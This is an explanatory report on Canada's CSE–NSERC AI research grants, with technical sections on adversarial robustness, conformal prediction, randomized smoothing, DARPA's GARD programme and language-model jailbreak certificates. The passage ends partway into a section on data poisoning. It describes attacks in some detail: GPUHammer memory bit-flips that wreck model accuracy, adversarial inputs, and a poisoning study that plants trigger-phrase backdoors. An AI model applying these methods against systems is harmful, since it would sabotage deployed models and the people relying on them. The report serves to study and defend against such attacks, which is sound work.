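A large project gets C$1.4 million a year for four years, or C$5.6 million in all, half from each funder. CSE and NSERC could also have split the money between two small projects. They accept no other partner organisation, and the grant covers all eligible research costs, according to slides from NSERC's 2023 webinar for applicants. The last of the four calls will fund only three years. If every call spends its full amount, the programme will cost C$21 million, half of it from CSE. That is little for CSE, since the same 2022 budget promised the agency extra annual funding that would reach C$238.2 million by late in the decade, as Reevely reported.

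CSE assessed applicants twice, according to NSERC's call. Applicants first sent a letter of intent of no more than three pages. NSERC checked that they were eligible for funding, and CSE screened the letters for fit with the topic, likely impact on its own operations, and scope for direct collaboration with its researchers. Only applicants who passed could submit a full proposal. Outside experts then assessed the full proposals on four equally weighted criteria: relevance and expected outcomes, the quality of the plan, the team, and the training offered to students. NSERC listed the proposals that deserved funding, and CSE chose from that list using the same three criteria as before.

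The outside experts could therefore reject weak proposals but couldn't choose the winner. An excellent proposal that was of no use to CSE would probably have failed at the first stage, before any independent scientist read it. NSERC's record of the decision lists only the winner, so the public can't tell how many proposals passed peer review or whether CSE turned down one the experts had rated higher.

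### Two weeks a year in Ottawa

The grant pays for unclassified research, but a group can receive it only if some members also do classified research at CSE. Those members work at the Tutte Institute for Mathematics and Computing, in the agency's headquarters in Ottawa. The institute dates from about 2011, and its work on data science and AI is mostly about extracting information from large, complex datasets.

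At least one lead researcher must be a Canadian citizen, eligible for a TOP SECRET clearance and willing to work at CSE for at least two weeks a year. That person must keep the clearance for all four years. Within a year of the award, the group must put forward more citizens who meet the same conditions, and keep doing so for the life of the grant. Students spend at least one semester at CSE, which hires them through its student programme. Professors and postdoctoral researchers go on secondment for varying periods. Their universities keep paying them, and CSE reimburses the salaries. If a group can't meet these terms, CSE may reject its letter or end the grant.

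NSERC's *Policy on Intellectual Property* states that the council "does not support secret or classified research". The programme complies because CSE pays for the classified work separately and the proposal describes only the open part. The two parts are still linked, since a professor who sends nobody to Ottawa can lose the open money too. Because the proposal leaves out the classified work, the outside experts who peer-review it never assess that work.

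The official texts differ in how openly they describe this condition. The call says that some members "will be required" to do classified work, while the webinar slides say that they "will be invited" to. The press releases announcing the winners in 2024 and 2025 don't mention the classified work.

### Data, models and people

NSERC's call divides research on robust, secure and safe AI into three approaches:

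- Data-centred research tries to improve the data before training. It includes finding out what a dataset contains and where it is biased, checking and cleaning it, and extending it with altered or artificial examples.
- Model-centred research takes poor data as given and tries to build models that cope with it.
- The call names a people-centred approach but doesn't define it. The term presumably includes how staff use a model's answers and who suffers when the answers are wrong.

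The selection criteria probably explain why CSE chose mathematics over the people-centred approach. CSE wanted projects on which its own researchers could collaborate. The Tutte Institute is a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists, few of whom study psychological questions such as why analysts believe AI output that sounds confident.

But the omission matters, because the NSA's journal lists blind trust by operators among the ways AI goes wrong, and cleaner data will not fix that. Users may even stop checking a model that is right more often.

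CSE said it would favour data-centred proposals because there was comparatively little research on data quality, though it gave no figures. A signals agency has another reason to care about data quality, which CSE didn't mention in the call. A company can often choose or commission its training data, whereas an agency that intercepts messages gets whatever its targets send, in fragments and in many languages.

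### Lie's group

The winner was "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems", led by David Lie, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto. His colleagues come from Toronto, Concordia, Waterloo and York. According to CSE (2024), the group aims to find ways of training models when reliable labelled data is lacking, without relying on untrusted models from outside. It also aims to develop techniques that make models robust, fair and interpretable (meaning that people can work out why a model gave a particular answer), and to write guidelines for using AI that help organisations comply with regulations and help auditors check that they do. Fairness and auditing are at least partly about people, so CSE did not apply its preference for mathematics very strictly.

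Official accounts differ on the size of the group. CSE describes a community that "includes 18 researchers", whereas NSERC (2024) refers to Lie "and his 18 co-applicants", which makes 19. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director David Lie and collaborators awarded $5.6 million for cutting-edge research* gives both figures. *Excited to be starting a $5.6M project on Secure and Safe AI*, on the page of Lie's University of Toronto laboratory, mentions 18 other collaborators. Nineteen is more likely, since NSERC handled the application and Lie presumably knows the size of his team.

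Thirteen of the others work in the University of Toronto's computer science department, according to the department's *SRI Director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million*. They include Sheila McIlraith, Colin Raffel, Gururaj Saileshwar and Nicolas Papernot. Papernot has also explained the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme in the Research Money article *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

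Lie told his institute that the work would cover "the entire AI pipeline", from checking that nobody has tampered with the data to protecting privacy during training. That is a lot to cover with C$1.4 million a year, which comes to about C$74,000 each if divided evenly among 19 people. The grant probably works best as a supplement to research that these laboratories were already doing, and the publications are best read as part of that wider research.

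### Flipping one bit

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), a paper from Saileshwar's laboratory, acknowledges both the CSE grant and a separate NSERC grant. It describes an attack on the memory chips that hold a model's weights while the model runs, rather than on the training data or the model's inputs.

Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and because the charge leaks away, the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, it can disturb a nearby row and flip a bit there. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, for more than a decade, but they had studied it mainly in the memory of ordinary processors. AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory is slower to respond and refreshes more often, which leaves an attacker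 less time.

Lin and colleagues got round these obstacles on an NVIDIA A6000, a GPU for workstations that cloud companies also rent out:

1. NVIDIA keeps secret which addresses lie in which part of the memory. The researchers worked it out by timing, since two accesses to different rows of the same memory bank take slightly longer.
2. They ran many threads in parallel, which brought them close to the theoretical maximum of 500,000 row openings per refresh cycle, five times what a simple program manages.
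3. The memory has a built-in defence that watches for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. It appeared to track 16 rows in each bank, so the researchers opened 17 or more, most of them decoys.

They found eight bits that they could flip in the four banks they tested. It is a tiny number, but one bit can be enough. Many models store each weight $w$ as a 16-bit number with a sign bit $s$, a five-bit exponent $E$ and a ten-bit fraction $M$:

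$$w = (-1)^{s}\times 2^{E-15}\times\left(1+\frac{M}{1024}\right)$$

If the highest bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, $E$ rises by 16, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can outweigh everything else the model computes.

The researchers tried this on five well-known image classifiers. They made 50 attempts on each model, moving the victim's data each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst outcome. The two flips that hit the top exponent bit cut average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Two other flips landed in the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reporting the worst of 50 attempts overstates the attack's effect, but not by much, since eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more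 than 99 per cent of a model's accuracy.

The attack needed favourable conditions, though. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the software that allocates memory had to reassign freed space immediately to the next user. Error correction, which stores extra bits to repair a single flip, was off. The method produced no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100, which is built for data centres. The flips also missed the critical bit in models that store weights as 32-bit numbers. Lin and colleagues recommended turning error correction on, which slowed AI tasks on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent.

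The 2025 advice was sound against the earlier attack, but operators who followed it are still exposed to a stronger one that the same laboratory has since built. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) opened the rows next to their target far more often than they opened the decoys. With error correction off, they got about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for the earlier attack. With it on, they still caused about one error an hour that the memory couldn't repair, and each one disabled the GPU until somebody reset it. They also used flips to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

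This is a practical risk for a government department that runs models on rented, shared GPUs. Even a thorough check of the model file before deployment would not help, because the damage happens in memory and leaves the file intact. An agency that runs its models only on its own machines is at less risk, unless the attacker already has access to them.

### Training without outside models

CSE announced that Lie's group would avoid "external, untrusted pre-trained foundation models". NSERC's announcement of the same award mentions the lack of labelled data but not outside models, and the university's doesn't mention outside models either. The concern about outside models seems to be CSE's own, and there are good reasons for it.

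Labelled data is scarce in secret work because an agency can't send intercepted messages to outsiders for labelling, as a company could with ordinary text. The usual remedy is to fine-tune somebody else's foundation model on the few labelled examples available.

But the agency usually can't inspect the data used to train the foundation model, so it can't rule out a planted backdoor, and fine-tuning on a few examples may not remove one. If the developer has published the weights, a hostile service can study them without having to steal them. Otherwise, the agency depends on a vendor that may withdraw access, as parts of the NSA found with Mythos 5.

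Doing without outside models usually gives weaker results. No university group with C$5.6 million can train anything close to a frontier model, so this research can't replace the general-purpose systems that agencies now want for summarising documents. It is more promising for narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a file is malicious or which language a recording is in, where a small model may be good enough and the people who must trust it can know everything that went into it.

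### The second call

In October 2024, CSE and NSERC asked for letters on a new topic, "exploratory analysis for unstructured data". This means finding out what is in a large pile of material that isn't organized in tables, such as text, images, sound, computer logs and program files. In July 2025 they gave another C$5.6 million to a project called ZenithVector. Benjamin Fung of McGill University leads the project, which has 14 co-applicants and collaborators, according to CSE (2025). They come from ten universities, including the Royal Military College of Canada, according to NSERC.

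The method first turns each item into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. A computer can then compare items by measuring the distance between their vectors. Checking a new item against 100 million others one by one is slow, so CSE wanted faster searches that skipped most of the comparisons, even if they occasionally missed a match. It also wanted ways to sort items into clusters, find items that fit no cluster, and reduce the vectors to a map that a person can explore on a screen. Finally, it asked for "disposable" models that an analyst could train in moments to test a hunch and then discard.

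Analysts could use such tools to find the closest relatives of a new piece of malware, or to find every intercepted message that resembles a given one. CSE acknowledges both uses in the NSERC call, which states that the Tutte Institute's tools support the analysis of both "cyber defence and signals intelligence data". The earlier call for research on robust AI was less direct and referred to CSE's mission in general terms.

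Some of the rules also changed. Practical applicability and "alignment with CSE activities" replaced the criterion about impact on CSE's operations. The new wording was milder, but CSE still made the final choice. The outside experts had previously judged only whether a team would collaborate well in general. They now had to consider what it had done to ensure effective collaboration with CSE, so the agency's interests became part of the peer review. Applicants also had to disclose any earlier partnership with CSE. If their work would advance a technology on the government's sensitive list, they had to certify that they had no ties to the foreign and other research organisations that the government lists as a risk.

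Both calls concern large, messy collections of data, which the Tutte Institute already works on. The second call describes exploration as a prerequisite for judging data quality, the subject CSE had favoured in the first. This suggests that CSE wants help with the data it holds and is interested in AI safety mainly as part of that problem, though two calls are not much evidence of a strategy. NSERC expects to launch the third call in 2027 and hasn't announced a topic. Unless the third or fourth call covers robust, secure and safe AI again, CSE's own spending on the subject under this programme will total C$2.8 million over four years.

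### Academic freedom and who gets left out

Christopher Parsons raised the main objections in 2022, when the government had announced the money but not the rules. He called the sum "pocket change" but expected it to alter the agency's relationship with universities. He said that some of the mathematics might improve mass surveillance, and that a researcher who worked only on the theory could pretend to be "a step removed" from that use while still contributing to it.

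The official reply is that the research is unclassified and that independent experts review it. This is a good answer to the fear of secret results, because NSERC's policy prohibits confidential results and any delay to a student's thesis defence. The policy binds both CSE and the universities through NSERC's terms of award. CSE may review papers before publication. It has no general veto, but authors need its permission to reveal CSE's confidential information.

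It is a weaker answer to the objection about the research agenda, because peer review tests whether a project is good science, not whether the topic deserved the money. CSE chose the topic and the winner, and half of the money came from a science council that could otherwise have spent it on other research. Any grant with an outside partner has this problem to some degree, but here no other partner is allowed to balance CSE's interests. However, Lie's project is broad and seems to give its members a lot of freedom. *GPUHammer* is about memory hardware, which the call doesn't mention and which would be an unlikely subject if CSE were dictating the research.

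The classified work raises a different problem, because a clearance restricts what its holder may read or discuss. Parsons's example was the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. They are widely available online but still classified, so an American professor with a clearance who is shown one must report it to the government. This would severely limit a scholar of surveillance but hardly affect someone who studies memory chips. Andrea Charron, who has held a high-level clearance, thought the problem manageable because people learn what is off limits. She also thought that academics who know an agency from the inside ask better questions. They may also become more sympathetic to the agency, which she considered an advantage, though a critic might disagree.

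Despite the citizenship rule, foreign researchers can join the open part of a project and publish with everyone else. But they can't take the semester at CSE, so they miss its pay and contacts. A professor who must keep supplying names of eligible citizens also has a reason to prefer citizens when choosing students. This is hard to reconcile with the programme's requirement that applicants consider equity, diversity and inclusion in their training plans.

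CSE reserves the right to approve every member of the group, including those who will do no classified work, and the call does not state the grounds on which it may refuse. Members must also agree that the funders, including CSE, may share personal information related to the grant with each other, though this wording looks like standard text for NSERC partnerships. NSERC may also end the grant if the government decides that the research or a researcher poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

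These powers would matter less if outsiders could see how CSE used them. If CSE published the number of people it had refused, without names or reasons, it would reveal no secrets and would show whether the worry is justified.

Researchers in the open half of the programme can report a flaw to the vendor without CSE's approval. Saileshwar's group reported its first attack to NVIDIA in January 2025 and then to the large cloud companies, and published the paper later that year. CSE may have been able to read the paper early, but it couldn't have kept the flaw from NVIDIA. If a student had found the same flaw during a semester at the Tutte Institute, CSE would have decided whether to tell NVIDIA.

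## Robustness: poor data, unfamiliar conditions and altered inputs

Training reduces a model's average error on the examples its makers collected. The usual test measures the average error on further examples from the same collection, so a good score shows that the model handles similar examples well. It shows much less about how the model performs in conditions that differ from the collection, or on an input that an adversary chose because the model gets it wrong.

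### What an average hides

Suppose a translation model mistranslates 5 per cent of sentences in the standard form of a language and 60 per cent in a dialect. If the dialect makes up 2 per cent of the test, the average error is only 6.1 per cent. If an agency then uses the model in a region where half the messages are in the dialect, the error rises to 32.5 per cent, even though the model is unchanged. Researchers refer to such a change in the inputs as distribution shift. The agency could have anticipated the higher error from a separate score for the dialect, but no such score exists for kinds of material that the test left out.

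An adversary can do more damage with much smaller changes. In an example from DARPA (2019), a self-driving car's model mistook a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign because of visual alterations that wouldn't mislead a person. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attacker can often reduce even a model with better than human accuracy to random guessing.

A simple linear model shows why small changes can matter. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a linear model multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results. If random noise moves every number slightly up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the total changes in proportion to the square root of 150,000. An attacker who knows the weights can push every number in the harmful direction, so none of the effects cancel. If the weights are similar in size, the attacker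 changes the total nearly 400 times as much as random noise of the same strength does. Neural networks aren't linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the input changes very slightly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a different goal for training. Instead of the average error on the examples as they are, the trainer minimises the average error after the worst allowed change to each one:

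$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance altering each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by starting from a random allowed change and improving it in small steps. At each step they worked out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the model's error, adjusted the pixels slightly in that direction, and brought the change back inside $S$ if it had left. They then trained the model on the altered images.

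Against their strongest attacks, the best resulting models kept 89 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 46 per cent on small colour photographs. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach", which was too optimistic. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include some of the best-known breakers of such defences, describes even this simplified problem of small, bounded changes as "largely unsolved". One difficulty is that a search finds a bad change without proving that no worse one exists. The trainer also has to choose $S$ in advance, and a change such as a sticker on a road sign may lie outside it.

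### Cleaning data and spotting what doesn't fit

NSERC's call for CSE names several remedies for poor data and unfamiliar conditions, though it gives no results for them.

Engineers validate and clean data before training. They look for duplicates, garbled characters, wrong labels and text filed under the wrong language. A common way to find wrong labels is to train a model on part of the data, then pick out items in the rest whose recorded labels the model assigns a very low probability. A person then checks those items, because a correctly labelled sentence in a rare dialect can look just like a mistake. Automatically deleting everything odd will make the model do even worse on that dialect.

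A system has to detect unfamiliar inputs while the model is in use. One warning sign is a low probability for the model's best answer, but this is unreliable because a model that has to choose among 20 languages can give one of them a high probability when the message is in a twenty-first. Another approach is to turn each message into a vector and measure its distance from the vectors of the training examples. That works only if the vectors separate familiar from unfamiliar material, which is hard to guarantee for a language that was not in the vector model's own training data.

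Anomaly detection looks for items that are unlike the rest of a collection, whether or not any model handles them badly. Its main problem is that false alarms can far outnumber the rare items that matter. Suppose 10 messages in a million matter, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. An analyst would then have to read about 10,000 flagged messages to find the nine. A detector that performs very well in a laboratory, where perhaps half the test items are anomalies, can be close to useless on intercepted traffic.

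### A 90 per cent guarantee from 99 examples

Uncertainty estimation, the last method in the call, is meant to show how far to trust each answer. Models usually attach a probability to every possible answer, but ordinary training does not ensure that answers given a 95 per cent probability are right 95 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction addresses this by checking the model against fresh labelled examples. It returns a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a frequency the user chooses.

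Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version. For a model that identifies the language of a message, with 99 fresh examples and a 10 per cent error allowance, it works like this:

1. For each of the 99 messages, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct language. This is the score, and a high score means the model did badly.
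2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary. The result is 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new message, keep every language whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.88, the set contains every language with a probability of at least 0.12. If the model gives a message a probability of 0.55 of being Ukrainian, 0.30 of being Russian and 0.15 of being Belarusian, the set contains all three languages.

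The guarantee comes from ranking the new message's score for its correct language alongside the other 99 scores, from lowest to highest. If all 100 messages come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct language. The probability is at least 90 per cent and, if no scores tie, at most 91 per cent.

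The guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the sets become too large to be useful. The 90 per cent is also an average, and a particular batch of 99 examples can easily give 87 or 93 per cent instead. The guarantee applies to all messages together, so coverage can be much lower on the dialect as long as higher coverage on the standard language makes up for it.

The same counting method can detect unfamiliar inputs without labels. An agency can score 99 ordinary messages by their distance from the training data, then flag any new message whose score is higher than the 90th smallest of these. At most about one in ten ordinary messages will be flagged by mistake, but the method sets no similar limit on how many unfamiliar messages it misses.

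### When the conditions change

All of this assumes that the calibration examples and the new ones are interchangeable, as they are when both are random draws from the same source. Statisticians call this exchangeability. If an agency calibrates on last year's messages and its targets have since moved to a different app, with different slang, a new message's score is no longer equally likely to take any of the 100 places.

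In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Every model fell well below its 90 per cent coverage target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

The remedy gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. It turns all the questions into vectors and trains a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. If the classifier gives a calibration question a 75 per cent chance of being new, and there are equal numbers of calibration and new questions, that question gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. This needs no answers to the new questions. Median coverage rose for every model, most where the ordinary method had done worst, and the sets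 of answers grew only modestly.

The method fails safely when the old questions are too different, although it then stops being useful. Lin and colleagues calculate an effective number of calibration examples from the weights $w_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective number of examples, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is 1,000 if a thousand old examples all have the same weight, but only about a handful if a handful carry nearly all the weight. The formulas imply that, with the recommended settings and a 10 per cent error allowance, the set contains every possible answer when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is below nine. The user can at least see from this that more labelled data is needed.

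A change in the mix of material is a milder problem. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested methods for detecting false model output. As the mix changed, the standard method stayed close to its target, but its results varied more than those of an adjusted version.

The guarantee can also fail when the messages stay the same and only the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the quantisation and temperature of eight small language models. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it fits into less memory, and temperature controls how even its probabilities are. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities in the example above become about 73 per cent Ukrainian, 22 per cent Russian and 5 per cent Belarusian. The ranking is the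 same, but Belarusian no longer meets the old cut-off.

On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with the models rounded to four bits and run at a temperature of 0.5, calibration under those same settings gave 90.2 per cent coverage. Calibration under the 11 other combinations of settings gave 63.9 per cent on average and 50.8 per cent at worst. Doula and Mühlhäuser chose a striking example, and on other tasks and models the loss was small or coverage rose above the target, but nobody can tell in advance which will happen. The safest remedy they tested is to calibrate separately for each combination and use the highest cut-off, though this produces larger sets.

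### A proof for small changes

Conformal prediction offers no protection against an attacker who picks the input, since a chosen input isn't a random draw. Randomised smoothing does, within a fixed distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight version of the result. Instead of classifying an image once, the user makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change to the image smaller than $R$ can alter the result:

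$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker limited to a change of that size could alter a single pixel by about 163 brightness levels out of 255, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each.

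The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that no classifier's votes can differ much between them. In the worst case, moving the image by a distance $d$ lowers the winning class's share of the votes from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. In the example, that share falls to one half at a distance of 0.64.

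Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates them from a large number of runs and accepts a tiny risk that the certificate is wrong. The larger cost is in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Certified distance | Accuracy with no attack | Correct and certified | Noise |
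|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Adding more noise increases the certified distance but also obscures the image. The certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change within that distance, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

### GARD, 2019 to 2024

In the same year, long before AI Forge, DARPA began a four-year programme on inputs designed to deceive models. According to the call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the field had become an arms race that attackers were winning. Existing defences worked against specific attacks. Training models on worst-case changes to their inputs was more general, but it was slow and protected only against the kind of change the trainer had planned for. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences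 against broad classes of attack, and a common place to test them.

The main measure was the share of lost accuracy that a defence restored. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time normally and 10 per cent under attack, a defence that brings it back to 66 per cent restores 56 of the 80 lost points and scores 0.7. DARPA's targets were above 0.3 after the first year, above 0.7 in the second phase and above 0.95 at the end, which in this example means more than 86 per cent accuracy under attack.

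A separate target was for new defences to work three times as well as an existing one for images, and a hundred times as well for sound and video. A defence can restore at most the whole loss, so these gains are possible only if the existing defence restores no more than a third of the loss for images and 1 per cent for sound and video. The sound and video targets therefore reflect how poor DARPA thought the existing defences were more than how good the new ones had to be.

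The programme left out robustness to general noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. It also left out military systems and datasets. Teams had to use published attacks and could not invent new ones. This made results easier to compare, but it was a serious weakness, because a defence that withstands every published attack may still fail against a new one designed for it. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks had broken many earlier defences.

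GARD's public legacy is mostly testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four products: Armory, a virtual testbed; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences; a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors; and a repository of sample defences that researchers can practise on. DARPA (2021) says Armory lets researchers change a scenario and run the test again. This helps show whether a defence works only under the conditions its inventor chose. The toolbox already existed outside the programme, and GARD developed it further.

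There is less evidence on how well the defences work. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. He gave no figures, and even the best defence in this field may still fail most of the time. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

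### Why text is harder

GARD required every team working on defences to handle still images, but made text optional. Images suited the mathematics because the bell-curve noise in Cohen and colleagues' proof can make a pixel slightly brighter. That noise has no direct equivalent for text, because a word can't change by a small amount in the same way.

Researchers therefore use other kinds of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with words of similar meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides most of a user's message at random, asks a model whether to refuse it, repeats this many times, and uses the majority answer. The certificate then covers a number of changed words instead of a distance.

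That number is small. Suppose a message has 100 words, each run shows the model 20 of them, and an attacker has replaced three. The chance that a run shows none of the three is

$$\frac{80\times 79\times 78}{100\times 99\times 98}\approx 0.51$$

The attacker has no influence in those runs but might flip every vote in the other 49 per cent, so a refusal is certain to survive only if it had more than 99 per cent of the votes to begin with. With four replaced words, no majority is large enough to guarantee that the refusal survives. Showing fewer words per run would extend the guarantee, but the model would have less information.

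The published condition for Cheng and colleagues' certificate is more lenient than this and looks wrong. In the same example, it would certify a refusal with only 51 per cent of the votes, even though an attacker who flipped 49 percentage points' worth of those votes would cut the refusal's share to about 2 per cent. Their experiments are more useful than their proof. On a Llama 3 model, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests. But these results measure resistance to known attacks, and certificates were supposed to offer more than that.

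Rando and colleagues make the more basic objection that a chatbot has no natural set $S$ to take the maximum over. Limiting the attacker to small changes makes sense for a photograph of a cat, because replacing the cat with a dog isn't an attack. But a chatbot that must never give out instructions for a weapon has to refuse whatever the wording, so the attacker can write an entirely new prompt. There is also no simple error to maximise, since people disagree about what counts as harmful. Rando and colleagues add that human attackers still found worse failures than automated search did, so a developer can't get a reliable worst case from automated search alone.

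They see little hope of principled defences for general-purpose models. That seems right for chatbots, but less so for components with a short list of possible answers, such as a classifier that filters material by labelling it safe or unsafe. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate for filters that judge text and images together. Earlier certificates treated the two separately, so they didn't cover an attacker who changes the caption and the picture at once. The new certificate still covers only small changes, and it applies to the filter, not the model behind it.

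### Noisy, multilingual and unlabelled data

For intelligence work, the results on changing conditions matter more than the certificates. A target writes the whole message, so a proof that covers changes to only three words offers little protection. Smoothing is more promising where an adversary can only slightly alter something that already exists and the model picks its answer from a fixed list. One example is a classifier of aerial photographs that an adversary tries to fool with camouflage patterns.

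Conformal prediction suits agencies well because it needs few labels. A linguist with a security clearance can label the 99 messages required, but they must be a random sample of current traffic, not just messages that somebody thought worth translating. An agency that wants a separate guarantee for each of 20 languages needs 1,980 labelled messages, and must label a new set when its sources change. If the linguist mislabels some messages because the recordings are bad, the 90 per cent guarantee applies to the linguist's labels rather than the correct ones.

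The reweighting method is attractive for the same reason, since a signals agency has plenty of unlabelled messages. But Lin and colleagues tested it on English exam questions that varied in subject, not in language. The method relies on similar messages having similar vectors, and a vector model trained mostly on English may not achieve this for a dialect that was rare in its training data. An agency would have to test the method on its own data before relying on it.

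Doula and Mühlhäuser's finding applies most directly. An agency that can't send intercepts to an outside company has to run models on its own machines, and may well compress them to fit. If the engineers who compress a model don't repeat the calibration, analysts may still see "90 per cent" on sets that are right much less often. Repeating it takes very little work, because the engineers can reuse the same labelled messages.

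None of these studies tests CSE's preference for work on data, because they all start from a finished model and try to measure or limit its errors. They also mostly depend on a fixed list of possible answers, which a summary of a hundred messages doesn't have. Lin and colleagues say that open-ended text will need new ways of scoring. For now, the guarantee that works for identifying a language doesn't extend to summaries, which are among the things agencies most want from language models.

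## Security: poisoned data, hidden triggers, supply chains and planted instructions

An attacker who can change a model's training data, weights or surrounding software can add new weaknesses, while one who can only alter the inputs of a finished model is limited to the weaknesses it already has. Few organisations build a model alone, so the attacker may get in through a company that the victim has never dealt with.

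The opportunities change as a model moves from data collection to use and retirement:

1. Developers gather training data from the web, from contractors and from their own users. An attacker can leave chosen material where they will collect it.
2. During training, an insider or intruder can change the examples, the score that the procedure minimises, or the code that runs it.
3. Once the weights exist as a file, an attacker can edit them, replace the file, hide malware in it or copy it.
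4. An organisation that fine-tunes a foundation model may inherit a backdoor from it, and also gives attackers a second chance to poison the data.
5. While the model is in use, an attacker can plant instructions in what it reads, question it to extract private data, or tamper with the hardware, as Saileshwar's group did by flipping bits in memory.
6. After the owner retires the model, old copies of the weights and data may still be worth stealing.

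Attackers find it hard to target poisoned data precisely because they can't see what else the developer has collected, but one successful attack can affect everyone who later uses the model. Planting an instruction in an e-mail takes almost no effort, though it usually affects only one agent.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Language models learn from more web text than anyone could read, and anybody can publish on the web. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, for instance 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. Larger models therefore looked safer, because they train on more text. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1 per cent of that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

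Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They work at UK AISI, the company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI) and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in all.

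The backdoor was a simple one. The model was supposed to write normally until it met a trigger phrase, and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without any further training. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

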